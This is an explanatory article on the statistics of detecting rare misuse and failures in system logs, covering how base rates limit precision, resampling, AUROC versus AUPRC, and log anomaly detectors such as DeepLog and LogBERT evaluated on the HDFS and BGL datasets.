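# Detecting rare misuse and failures in the logs of deployed systems

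## Why rare events are hard to learn and to measure

Servers, networks, chatbots and AI agents keep logs of their events, requests or conversations. Operators search these logs for failures, such as a disk about to die, and for misuse, such as a login with a stolen password or a chatbot user who wants help with a cyberattack. The logs are too long for people to read in full, so operators train detectors, programs that score each logged event and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. This is difficult mostly because nearly every logged event is harmless. A detector has very few examples of failures and misuse to learn from, and it has to avoid raising alerts on an enormous number of harmless events.

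A positive is an event the detector should flag, and a negative is one it should leave alone. Prevalence is the share of all logged events that are positives. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positives the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of negatives it flags. Precision is the share of flagged events that are positives. The person reading the alerts notices precision, because at a precision of 10%, nine in ten alerts waste their time.

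### How prevalence limits precision

Precision follows from the other quantities. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, a fraction $\pi r$ of all events are positives with an alert and a fraction $(1-\pi)f$ are negatives with an alert, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) uses this formula to calculate precision at attack rates that differ from those in its test data. This is valid only if $r$ and $f$ do not change with prevalence, that is, if positives become rarer without otherwise changing and the mix of negatives stays the same.

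If a service has 10 million sessions a day and 1 in 100,000 is misuse, it has 100 misuse sessions a day. A detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 sessions, which is about 10,000. Its precision is therefore 0.9%, since only 90 of the roughly 10,090 flagged sessions are misuse.

Better recall hardly helps. Perfect recall would add ten true alerts and bring precision to just under 1%. The same formula written as odds makes the reason plain:

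$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{r}{f}$$

For a precision of 50%, the left side equals 1, so $r/f$ must equal the odds against misuse, which are about 100,000 to 1. Recall can't exceed 1, so the ratio can only be that large if $f$ is very small. At 90% recall, the false positive rate must fall to about nine in a million.

A detector with 0.9% precision is still useful. Misuse is about 900 times as common among the flagged sessions as in the whole log, and a slower, more careful second detector could read only those sessions. If the second detector also had 90% recall, a false positive rate of 0.8% would be enough for 50% precision. However, its negatives would be the 10,000 harmless sessions that the first detector wrongly flagged. Many of them will be hard negatives, harmless events that closely resemble a positive, so a false positive rate measured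 on ordinary traffic won't show how well the second detector will do on them.

### How many cases a test needs

A false positive rate of nine in a million is also hard to demonstrate. Suppose the true rate is $p$, and a tester runs the detector on $n$ harmless cases drawn independently from real traffic. The chance of seeing no false alarm is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

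because $\ln 0.05$ is very nearly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Read the other way round, $n$ cases without a false alarm put an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the false positive rate, with 95% confidence. For nine in a million that takes about 333,000 harmless cases and not one false alarm. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 527,000. A test on 5,000 harmless prompts, passed without a fault, still leaves room for a rate of 0.06%, which on this service would mean 6,000 false alerts a day.

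| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision at 90% recall | Harmless cases without a false alarm needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% | 30,000 |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 50% | 333,000 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 90% | 3,000,000 |

A tester can count a detector's false positives without labeling every session. If 1 session in 100,000 is misuse, a random draw of 333,000 sessions contains about three cases, so nearly all the sessions are negatives and the tester needs to read only those the detector flags. Measuring recall takes far more labeling, because the missed positives are among the sessions that weren't flagged. The straightforward way to find them is to label sessions at random. Finding 50 positives this way takes 5 million labels on average, and 6.2 million for a 95% chance of getting that many. At a minute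 per label, 5 million labels would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. Even then the estimate is rough. If the detector flags 45 of the 50, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 78% to 97%. Sampling high-scoring sessions more heavily, with known probabilities, greatly reduces the labeling needed, but only for positives that the detector already scores fairly high.

### Small shares and small numbers

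*Mining with Rarity*, a 2004 survey by Weiss, distinguishes relative rarity, where positives are a small share of the data, from absolute rarity, where there are few of them. If one percent of records are positive, a thousand records contain ten positives and ten million contain a hundred thousand. The imaginary service sees 36,500 cases of misuse a year, which would be plenty to learn from if they were labelled, but it lacks labelled positives.

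For many purposes the number matters and the share does not. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, gives some sizes: 20 positives in 1,000 records are a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be fine, and 2,000 in 100,000 are ample, although the share is 2% every time. Logistic regression, the model in question, adds up weighted features of an event to get the log-odds that it is a positive. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, showed that it underestimates the probability of rare events, and for a simplified case with one feature of known weight they approximate the error in the model's constant term as

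$$\frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $\bar\pi$ the average probability of a positive. When $\bar\pi$ is tiny this comes to about $-1/(2n\bar\pi)$, and $n\bar\pi$ is simply the expected number of positives. The negatives have dropped out. Five positives make the estimated probabilities about 10% too low and fifty make them 1% too low, whether a thousand negatives accompany them or a billion. Real detectors have to estimate many weights at once and need more. A common rule of thumb, which Allison repeats, asks for ten positives per weight.

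Rarity also occurs inside a class. A rare class is a whole category with few members, while Weiss uses "rare case" for a small subgroup within a category, even a common one. In Weiss's illustration, a class has one large region and four small ones. The learner finds the large region, draws the wrong borders around three of the small ones and misses the fourth. Two mislabelled points are enough to wipe out a small region, while four leave the large one unchanged. Real data show a similar pattern. In a study of thirty data sets that Weiss cites, the vast majority of errors came from the parts of the classifier based on few training examples.

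"Misuse" is a class made up of subclasses of very different sizes. A team might hold 10,000 labelled positives, of which 9,900 are spam and the other hundred are spread across a dozen more serious offences. A coarse label covers the whole class, and a fine label covers one subclass. A detector that catches all the spam and nothing else has 99% recall on the coarse label, but it misses all the more serious offences. Balancing positives against negatives does not fix this. Weiss describes experiments on artificial data in which learners mastered a complicated class only after the experimenters had also balanced the subgroups inside it. Doing that with real data requires knowing that the subgroups exist.

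### Weights, resampling and thresholds

The usual first response to imbalance is to make positives count for more. Class weighting does this in the training objective. Weighted logistic regression maximises

$$w_+\sum_{\text{positives}} \ln p_i \;+\; w_-\sum_{\text{negatives}} \ln (1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability that event $i$ is a positive, so with $w_+ = 10$ and $w_- = 1$ each positive counts as ten. Oversampling, in its simplest form, puts ten copies of each positive into the training set, which changes the sum in exactly the same way. Undersampling discards nine negatives in ten and has the same effect on average, with less data. Moving the threshold leaves the training alone and changes only the score at which an alert goes out.

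In a well-specified logistic model, one whose assumed form matches reality, all of these come to the same thing. Suppose the training set keeps each positive with probability $s_1$ and each negative with probability $s_0$, whatever their features. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an event with features $x$ is a positive are then $s_1/s_0$ times what they were. The log-odds rise by $\ln(s_1/s_0)$, and $x$ does not appear in that expression: every event moves up by the same amount. King and Zeng's "prior correction" undoes the shift by subtracting

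$$\ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right]$$

from the constant term, where $\tau$ is the true prevalence and $\bar y$ the share of positives in the training set. The weights on the features need no correction.

For the service above, training on equal numbers of positives and negatives shifts the log-odds by 11.5. A score of 0.5 from the resulting model corresponds to a real probability of 1 in 100,000, and a score of 0.99 to about 1 in 1,000. Balancing doesn't change how the model ranks events, so the original model can reach any combination of recall and false positive rate that the balanced model can, using a different threshold. Balancing therefore adds no information about what misuse looks like. In *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101* (2000), Provost complained of seeing many studies in which researchers "solved" imbalance by resampling without considering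 whether setting the threshold properly would have been enough. Standard software sets the threshold at 50%, and a model trained on unbalanced data seldom raises an alert at that threshold when the events are very rare.

In practice, the equivalence fails often enough that reweighting is still sometimes useful. If the model has the wrong form, the best-fitting weights on the features depend on which examples count most, so reweighting changes the order of events, for better or worse. King and Zeng note that, with a large sample and a wrong functional form, weighting can beat their correction of the constant term. (Their weighting is the reverse of the usual kind, since they discard most negatives and then weight the rest back up to their true share.) In *C4.5, Class Imbalance, and Cost Sensitivity*, Drummond and Holte found that undersampling was a reasonable standard for comparison with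 the decision-tree program C4.5, while oversampling often made little difference when the penalties for errors changed. If a neural network trained on random batches of 256 sessions from this service, only about one batch in 390 would contain a positive.

Undersampling also saves money on data collection. A negative that the model already rates as very unlikely to be positive adds almost no information, so King and Zeng recommend collecting every positive and seldom more than two to five times as many negatives. In their example, 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of country pairs were at war, and they estimate a saving of roughly 99% in data collection. But they were estimating the effects of a few variables. A detector that may flag only nine harmless sessions in a million has to classify unusual harmless sessions correctly, and a sample of a few hundred negatives will contain hardly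 any of them.

Choosing the weights is partly guesswork. A common default sets the ratio of positive to negative weights equal to the ratio of negatives to positives in the data. *Weighting Methods for Rare Event Identification From Imbalanced Datasets* (2021) reports that on spam data this weighting was too strong with 200 positives and 2,000 negatives, and too weak with 2 positives and 10 negatives. It concludes that the absolute number of positives matters far more than their ratio to negatives. This agrees with King and Zeng's formula, but a training set of twelve emails is weak evidence for it.

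SMOTE, a more elaborate form of oversampling, creates new positives between an existing positive and its nearest positive neighbours. This can smooth the region around known examples, but it cannot add kinds of misuse that those examples don't represent.

### Doing without positives, or choosing what to label

An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of misuse to learn from. It learns what normal events look like and flags events that differ from them. It can therefore in principle flag a kind of misuse that nobody has seen before, but it misses misuse that looks ordinary. Provost mentions this approach for data in which whole aspects of the rare class have no examples. Because misuse is rare, false alerts can still outnumber true ones. Harmless sessions are often unusual too, and if one in a thousand is unusual enough to be flagged, the service again gets 10,000 false alerts a day.

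Active learning addresses the shortage of labels by using the current model to select which unlabelled events people label next, then retraining it with the new labels and repeating the process. The selected events may be those with the highest scores or those for which the model's prediction is least certain. With the detector from the example, reviewers who label only flagged sessions find one positive in every 112, compared with one in 100,000 when they label sessions at random. They therefore need about 5,600 labels to find 50 positives, instead of 5 million.

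When logs are selected for review by model score, the new positives resemble those the model could already recognise, and a kind of misuse that scores low may never reach a reviewer. King and Zeng's correction also requires a random sample within each class, which this selection does not provide. In their example, a study takes its liver cancer patients from the local hospital and its healthy subjects from the whole country, so the model partly learns who goes to hospital. Similarly, if a misuse detector's positives all come from user complaints and its negatives come from general traffic, it can partly learn what people complain about.

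### Whether a detector can beat ignoring the rare class

On the imaginary service, a detector that never raises an alert is right 99.999% of the time. In *Severe Class Imbalance* (2005), Drummond and Holte use facts like this to make a general argument. They judge a classifier by the fraction of error, or cost, it removes compared with always predicting the common class. If always predicting the common class is wrong 1% of the time and a classifier is wrong 0.4% of the time, the reduction is 0.6. They argue that under severe imbalance, even the best possible classifier often achieves a reduction close to zero.

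In one analysis, the scores of positives and negatives follow two overlapping normal curves, and the classifier is Bayes optimal, meaning that no algorithm can beat it on those inputs. With curves that give a 10% error rate when the classes are equally common, the classifier makes 80% fewer errors than always predicting negative would. That reduction falls to about 50% at ten negatives per positive and about 25% at fifty. Extending the same calculation to 100,000 negatives per positive gives a reduction of about 0.03%. At that ratio the optimal classifier flags almost nothing and catches only about one positive in 1,500, because negatives outnumber positives at all but the most extreme scores.

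The result depends on the shape of the curves. Fatter tails make it worse, and with one such distribution the optimal classifier is no better than the trivial one at an imbalance of eight to one. With two overlapping uniform distributions, which have no tails, the optimal classifier keeps the same advantage over the trivial one at any imbalance, because some scores occur only among positives. Drummond and Holte conclude that a lasting advantage needs "pure" regions that hold a large fraction of each class. Whether misuse has such regions depends on the detector's inputs. Two sessions with similar request counts may be easy to tell apart by their text, so better inputs can allow better performance than any algorithm could reach with the original ones.

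The discussion so far treats a miss and a false alert as equally bad. By that measure the example detector, with 10 misses and 10,000 false alerts a day, does about a hundred times worse than no detector, which has 100 misses. If a miss instead counts as much as $c$ false alerts, the daily weighted total is $10c + 10{,}000$ with the detector and $100c$ without it, so the detector is better once $c$ exceeds about 111. At $c = 1{,}000$ it reduces the total by 80%. If checking an alert takes five minutes, $c = 1{,}000$ makes a miss equivalent to 83 hours of a reviewer's time, which seems low for a serious intrusion and too high for a single spam message.

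Drummond and Holte's analysis combines the class ratio with the cost ratio, so a miss that costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm turns an imbalance of 100,000 to 1 into one of 100 to 1. But a weak detector still helps little at that ratio. The optimal classifier for the normal curves above removes only about 20% of the cost, and it catches 30 of the day's 100 positives while raising some 10,000 false alerts. In a companion paper, *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, Drummond and Holte accept that users must put up with many false alarms if the events are costly. In practice, staffing limits how many they can handle, since 10,000 alerts a day at five minutes each would occupy about a hundred full-time reviewers.

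The argument also assumes that the losses from individual errors add up, and Drummond and Holte exempt tasks where finding a few positives is enough. Some misuse detection fits this exemption, since an operator who closes an account after catching one of its fifty abusive sessions does not need to find the other forty-nine.

One remedy is to redefine the task to use coarser units. A system can predict which car of a train will have a failure instead of which wheel will fail, and an earlier system for detecting phone fraud classified days of use instead of single calls. Failures and fraud are more prevalent among these coarser units, and the predictions keep much of their benefit because a mechanic or an investigator can find the exact wheel or call once the alert has narrowed the search.

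### AUROC and AUPRC

Researchers usually compare detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, so they need a measure that covers all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, which does not depend on prevalence. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, does depend on prevalence. A detector that scores at random gets an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, here 0.00001.

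A detector can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alerts. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, the example detector, with its precision of 0.9%, has an AUROC of 0.999. The detector that reaches 50% precision at the same recall has an AUROC of 0.99996. A difference of about 0.001 therefore separates an unusable queue of alerts from a workable one. Measured results show the same problem at much higher prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues report that their detector of hijacked agents has an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of sessions are attacks.

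*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that when positives are rare, readers of a ROC plot (the curve behind AUROC) wrongly take a low false positive rate as a sign of reliable predictions. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) replies that imbalance does not inflate AUROC. Its simulations applied classifiers of fixed skill to data with 1, 10 and 50% positives. AUROC stayed constant, while AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, changed so much with the share of positives that no simple rescaling made the values comparable. At the same point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with 10% positives and 0.39 with 1%. The two papers largely address different questions, because AUROC measures how well a detector separates positives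 from negatives, while AUPRC also depends on how common positives are in the data. An AUPRC from a test set that is half attacks is therefore a poor guide to a log where attacks are 1 in 100,000.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to the widespread rule that imbalance by itself calls for AUPRC. They found the rule in 424 papers, 167 of which cited nothing for it. Their analysis writes both measures as averages over thresholds $t$ drawn from the scores of the positives:

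$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[f(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right]$$

Here $f(t)$ is the false positive rate at threshold $t$, and the extra denominator is the share of all events that score above $t$. This share is small at high thresholds, so false positives there lower AUPRC more. Swapping a negative with the positive just below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more the nearer the pair is to the top. The choice of metric should therefore depend on which mistakes matter in use. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when the use is unknown or when misses are the more serious error, and AUPRC when false positives are serious and fairness between groups is not a concern.

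The qualification about groups matters for logs with many kinds of traffic. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with positives at 5% in one and 1% in the other, and repeatedly picked the best of several random changes to the scores. Picking by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while picking by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. On four real data sets, the effect was mild and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the effect grew as the difference in prevalence increased. If misuse is common in one topic and rare in another, a team that selects models by AUPRC may be tuning for the common topic without noticing.

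Richardson and colleagues' advice to use AUROC when misses are serious applies less well to log monitoring, because it depends on the operator setting a low threshold. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a false positive rate of even 1% means 100,000 false alerts a day. No operator can set the threshold that low, so 99% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis covers settings that nobody will use. Richardson and colleagues also offer a partial AUROC that stops at a chosen false positive rate. Their cut-off of 10% suits biology, but a log monitor would need one several thousand times smaller.

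Other papers reject both areas when false alerts are the main constraint. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in the gullet, notes that neither area reflects the burden of false positives on the system's users. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead maximises recall under a cap on the share of alerts that are false. For the service above, a cap of one half means measuring recall at a false positive rate of about nine in a million, which requires a test set with several hundred thousand negatives.

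## Failures in server logs, detected by learning what is normal

Most research on finding failures in server logs uses the same few public datasets. In two of the most popular, HDFS and BGL, failures make up several percent of events, which is thousands of times their prevalence in the imaginary service above. A detector that looks precise on these datasets could still produce mostly false alerts on a service where failures are that rare.

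### Two public datasets

HDFS, the Hadoop Distributed File System, cuts large files into blocks and stores copies of the blocks on many machines. According to *Loghub* (2020), which describes a collection of public logs, a 203-node cluster wrote the HDFS dataset's 11,175,629 lines in 38.7 hours while running benchmark workloads, and people labelled the anomalies with handcrafted rules. Each line contains the ID of the block it concerns, so researchers group all the lines about one block into a session. This gives 575,061 sessions of about 19 lines each, of which 16,838 (2.93%) are anomalous.

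BGL is a log from BlueGene/L, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Labs with 131,072 processors. The log covers seven months. It has 4,747,963 lines, of which 348,460 (7.34%) are alerts, according to *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024). Its lines have no identifier that separates one job from another, as *Improving log-based anomaly detection through learned adaptive filter* (2025) explains, so researchers split the log into windows and treat a window as anomalous if it contains at least one alert.

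Window lengths vary a lot between studies. *On the Effectiveness of Log Representation for Log-based Anomaly Detection* (2023) uses six-hour windows, which average about 6,600 lines, while *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) uses 100-line windows. Of the 47,479 shorter windows, 10.1% are anomalous. The alerts come in bursts, and an anomalous window contains 73 of them on average. If they were scattered at random, nearly every 100-line window would contain at least one.

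### From log lines to alerts

The classic detectors for these logs are anomaly detectors. They first turn each line into a template. Here is an invented log from a small backup program:

| Log line | Template |
|---|---|
| Opened connection to store-3 | A: Opened connection to * |
| Sent file 118, 2.1 MB | B: Sent file *, * MB |
| Checksum correct for file 118 | C: Checksum correct for file * |
| Sent file 119, 0.4 MB | B |
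| Checksum correct for file 119 | C |
| Closed connection to store-3 | D: Closed connection to * |

A parser replaces the variable parts of each log line with placeholders. The resulting template corresponds roughly to one print statement in the program, so millions of different lines reduce to a small set of templates, 29 for HDFS and 2,746 for BGL with the parser that Xiao and colleagues used. Grouping the lines by session or window then gives a sequence of templates, here A B C B C D.

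Du, Li and colleagues, in *DeepLog* (2017), treated such sequences as sentences in a simple language and trained a network to predict the next word. The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. Given the $h$ most recent templates, it outputs a probability for each template in the vocabulary:

$$\Pr(m_t = k \mid m_{t-h}, \ldots, m_{t-1})$$

With $h = 2$, the backup log provides four training examples: A B is followed by C, B C by B, C B by C, and B C by D.

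DeepLog flags a line if its template is not among the $g$ most probable ones. After B C, the program may normally send another file (B) or close the connection (D), so $g$ has to be at least 2. Suppose a faulty run logs A B D because the program skipped the checksum. After A B, the network ranks C first, so DeepLog would flag D with $g = 1$. With $g = 2$ it might not, because D could rank second even if it is very improbable. A larger vocabulary makes this less likely, but a $g$ large enough for the least predictable points in a program still accepts too many templates at the predictable ones.

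Templates also discard the values in each line, so a line reporting that file 119 was 0.0 MB has the same template as one reporting a normal size. DeepLog therefore trains another model for each template on these values and the time since the previous line. When an operator marks an alert as false, DeepLog can update its weights to accept the pattern that triggered it.

Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on less than 1% of the HDFS entries, all normal, and reported almost 100% detection accuracy on the rest. A detector that never raised an alert would be right on about 97% of HDFS sessions. In *LogBERT*, Guo, Yuan and Wu (2021) later trained DeepLog on about 5,000 normal HDFS sequences and measured 69% recall and 88% precision.

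LogBERT, their own detector, fills in blanks instead of predicting the next line. It hides a random share of the templates in a sequence and predicts each from the templates on both sides, using a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A second training objective pulls the vectors $h_j$ that represent whole normal sequences towards their mean $c$, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert h_j - c\rVert^2$$

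LogBERT flags a sequence when more than $r$ of the hidden templates fall outside the top $g$ predictions. The allowance $r$ matters because each additional prediction adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose that on normal logs one prediction in 1,000 fails, independently of the others, and that a single failure triggers an alert. A detector that checked every line would then flag 1.9% of normal 19-line HDFS sessions. It would flag 43% of normal BGL windows with 562 lines, the average for the five-minute windows that Guo and colleagues used.

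LogBERT had higher recall than DeepLog, at 78% versus 69% on HDFS and 92% versus 83% on BGL, with about the same precision. Most of this performance came from training the model to fill in the blanks. With that objective alone, it did only slightly worse on BGL, while the second objective alone was nearly useless on HDFS. The test counts imply false positive rates of about 0.22% on HDFS and 2.9% on BGL. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, even the HDFS false positive rate would give a precision of 0.35%.

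### How the test split changes the winner

Such scores also depend on how researchers divide the data into training and test sets, because both logs are repetitive. Xiao and colleagues counted how often each template occurs in each session and found only 589 distinct sets of counts among the 575,061 HDFS sessions. About 98% of sessions have the same template sequence as at least one other session. When a random split puts 70% of sessions in the training set, 99.95% of the HDFS test sessions have the same counts as some training session. The figure for BGL windows is 88%. A lookup table of labelled patterns could therefore do well on such a test without capturing anything general about failures.

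The study compared six detectors under splits with and without this overlap. Unlike DeepLog and LogBERT, all six are supervised, so they train on labelled anomalies as well as normal examples. Three use template counts, one uses template order, and two use the words in the templates. For HDFS, the alternative split is group-disjoint, which means it keeps all sessions with identical counts on the same side, so every test pattern is new. For BGL, it is chronological, with the first 70% of windows for training and the rest for testing. The scores below are average precision, a stepwise calculation of AUPRC.

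| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, group-disjoint | BGL, random | BGL, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | **0.867** | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Counts, random forest | **1.000** | 0.743 | **0.998** | 0.388 |
| Counts, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.692 | **0.998** | 0.448 |
| Order, LSTM | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Words, logistic regression | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.916 | 0.205 |
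| Words, XGBoost | **1.000** | 0.624 | 0.992 | **0.676** |

When the data is split at random, most detectors are close to perfect and the differences between them mean little. On new HDFS patterns, the simplest model rises from fifth place to first, and word-based XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) falls from a tie for first to last. On later BGL windows, the same XGBoost model ranks first by a wide margin.

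Changes in the log vocabulary probably explain much of the BGL result. Of the 2,746 templates, 1,222 first appear in the test period, and 55.5% of the anomalous test windows contain at least one of them. Detectors based on counts or order have to treat all new templates as the same unknown item. A word-based detector can place a new template near old ones that share its words, although 418 of the new templates contain no word in the detector's vocabulary.

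The HDFS ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Scores varied widely over the five ways of assigning groups, with standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.24. The share of anomalies in the test sets also ranged from 2.5% to 7%, which by itself changes average precision. A single chronological split isn't enough to rank methods either. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the first half of BGL and tested on the next tenth, count-based XGBoost beat the word-based version by 0.902 to 0.838, but it lost to that version in each of the next three periods.

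The other splits come closer than a random split to measuring what a trained detector would add, because operators hardly need one for failures that exactly match ones they have already labelled. A random split is still partly realistic, since real logs do repeat.

### Resampling on real logs

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Data Resampling for Deep Learning-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, tested whether resampling helps supervised networks when failures are rare. They left out HDFS because existing detectors had F1 scores above 0.98 on it (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Their 5,580 runs covered three networks, ten resampling methods, three window sizes and four logs, three from supercomputers (BGL, Thunderbird and Spirit) and one from Huawei's cloud. They trained on the first 80% of each log and tested on the rest.

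The simplest method, duplicating raw anomalous sequences, did best. In all 36 combinations of network, log and window size, it ranked in the top two groups of methods on at least two of the overall measures. SMOTE beat no resampling in 34 combinations. Randomly discarding raw normal sequences did so in 30, and two more elaborate ways of choosing what to discard did so in only 11 and 7.

Oversampling usually worked best when it cut the ratio of normal to anomalous sequences to a quarter of its original value, and undersampling when it cut the ratio to three quarters. These were the strongest oversampling and the mildest undersampling that Ma and colleagues tried, so the best ratios may lie outside the tested range. Both settings also left the data far from balanced. On Thunderbird with 20-line windows, the strongest oversampling raised the share of anomalies from 0.16% to only 0.66%.

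Some effects don't fit the logistic model of the previous section, in which resampling only shifts every score by the same amount. On Thunderbird with 50-line windows, duplicating anomalies raised one network's precision from 17% to 92% and lowered its recall from 46% to 35%. These recall figures are rough because the test set held only 29 anomalous windows. A uniform upward shift could not have lowered recall at a fixed threshold, so the duplication must have changed what the network learned. Discarding a quarter of the normal windows cut the same network's recall to zero. Fewer normal examples should, if anything, make alerts more likely, so the cause was probably some peculiarity of the training rather than the new class ratio.

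Window size sometimes mattered more than resampling. Without resampling, the same network's F1 on BGL fell from 0.97 with 20-line windows to 0.51 with 100-line windows.

### What a 35% attack share can fix

Chagna and Goldschmidt (2026), in *Next-Generation Cyberattack Detection with Large Language Models*, report a more complete failure on logs of simulated attacks in company networks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, to classify log samples as attack or normal. They then built test sets of 10,000 samples, with the percentage of attacks ranging from 0 to 100%. RoBERTa labelled every sample normal in every test set. They also tested LogBERT, which found none of the attacks in the sets with 20, 40, 60 and 80% attacks, and 3,418 of the 10,000 in the set with only attacks.

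Chagna and Goldschmidt take this as evidence that both models fail at realistic attack shares, and that LogBERT begins to detect attacks once they make up most of the test set. But recall depends on the model, its threshold and the kind of attacks in the test set, so adding or removing normal samples can't change it if those stay the same. A detector with 34% recall should have found about 2,700 of the 8,000 attacks in the 80% set, and chance can't plausibly explain finding none. Either the attacks in the last test set were different, or something else changed, such as a threshold that depends on the test data or the way the samples formed sequences.

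LogBERT's false positive rate, by contrast, stayed between about 0.4% and 1% in every set that contained normal samples, roughly as expected of a fixed detector. RoBERTa's result doesn't depend on the share of attacks in the test set. RoBERTa was useless at the threshold used, but it may still have given attacks higher scores than normal samples, in which case a lower threshold would have detected some of them.

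Chagna and Goldschmidt respond by training their own detector, a small language model, on a dataset in which about 35% of the log entries belong to attacks. Training on a higher share of attacks can prevent a collapse at the default threshold. Raising the share from the 2% in their natural data to 35% increases the log-odds predicted by a well-specified logistic model by about 3.3, which has the same effect as lowering its threshold. Having more attack examples may also help the model, but that benefit comes from their number, not their share.

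When attacks make up 35% of a test set, a collapsed model is easy to notice, because always answering "normal" gives 65% accuracy, rather than the 98% it would give if attacks made up 2%. The higher share also gives a more exact measurement of recall for the same number of samples. However, it cannot show how precise the alerts will be in use. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 98% when 35% of samples are attacks, but only 65% when 2% are. Chagna and Goldschmidt argue that 30–40% is realistic during an active incident response, which would make a 35% test set reasonable for that use. For their final detector, however, they report speed and cost (0.2 to 0.5 seconds per session and at most $50 a day) but not recall or a false positive rate.

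### How many failures a supervised detector needs

A team with only a handful of labelled failures may get better results by training an anomaly detector without them. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) looked for the point at which training on the labelled failures becomes the better choice. They simulated machines with healthy measurements in three clusters and faulty ones spread over a surrounding sphere, in versions with two and ten features. They trained 14 detectors on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which between 0.05% and 20% were faulty, and compared their AUROC on about 40,000 new examples.

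The number of faulty examples mattered much more than their share of the data, in line with Allison's argument about rare events. Adding healthy examples made little difference. With up to 20 faulty examples, anomaly detectors always performed better on average. The best were kNN, which scores an example by its distance to its nearest neighbours, and LOF, which compares the density of data around an example with the density around its neighbours.

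With two features, supervised methods performed best from 40 faulty examples onward in training sets of 1,000 or 5,000, and from 50 onward in sets of 10,000. With ten features, semi-supervised methods took the lead at 40 faulty examples. The strongest of these, XGBOD, feeds the scores of several anomaly detectors into a supervised classifier as extra features.

Switching too early from kNN to a detector trained on labelled faults could lower performance more than a later switch raised it. With ten features and only five faulty examples in 1,000, kNN had an AUROC between 95% and 98% in nearly all simulations, while a supervised support vector machine ranged from 36% to 92%. With 50 faulty examples in 10,000, XGBOD reached 97–98%, kNN reached about 97%, and the best possible detector scored 99%.

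Teams with so few failures will also struggle to tell which detector is best, because cross-validation on five faulty examples tests each model on one failure at a time. When Wheat and colleagues chose the detector with the best validation score on the smallest training sets, its AUROC on new data could be 13 points lower with ten features and 48 points lower with two.

The crossover at around 40 is at best a rough guide for server logs. Logs can have thousands of templates, and the simulated faults in the test data came from the same distribution as those in training. A new kind of failure would push the crossover higher, in favour of anomaly detectors. The anomaly detectors also needed some labels, because Wheat and colleagues removed all faulty examples from the detectors' training data and used labelled ones to tune the settings. AUROC is also a poor measure of performance at the very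 low false positive rates that log monitoring requires.

### Labelling single lines

Apart from DeepLog, the log detectors described so far flag a whole session or window, and an operator still has to find the line responsible. *FAME* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a production system in which clearing each false alert meant reading about 300 lines and took roughly 2.5 engineer-hours. Its detector classifies each line separately. It is supervised, but it spreads its labels across the message templates so that they don't all go to common messages.

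People first label at most $K$ recent lines from each template. For every template, a large language model (LLM) then receives the number of lines, whether the labelled lines include normal and anomalous ones, and up to one example of each. It groups the templates into "failure domains", such as memory errors or network faults, and puts the rest in a general group. This happens once, before deployment, and smaller models then process the log. The first decides whether a line belongs to any failure domain, and the second chooses which. If all labelled lines in that domain were anomalous, FAME flags the line immediately. If they were mixed, a classifier trained for that domain decides. Lines outside every failure domain go to a general classifier, which can still catch failures that the first model missed.

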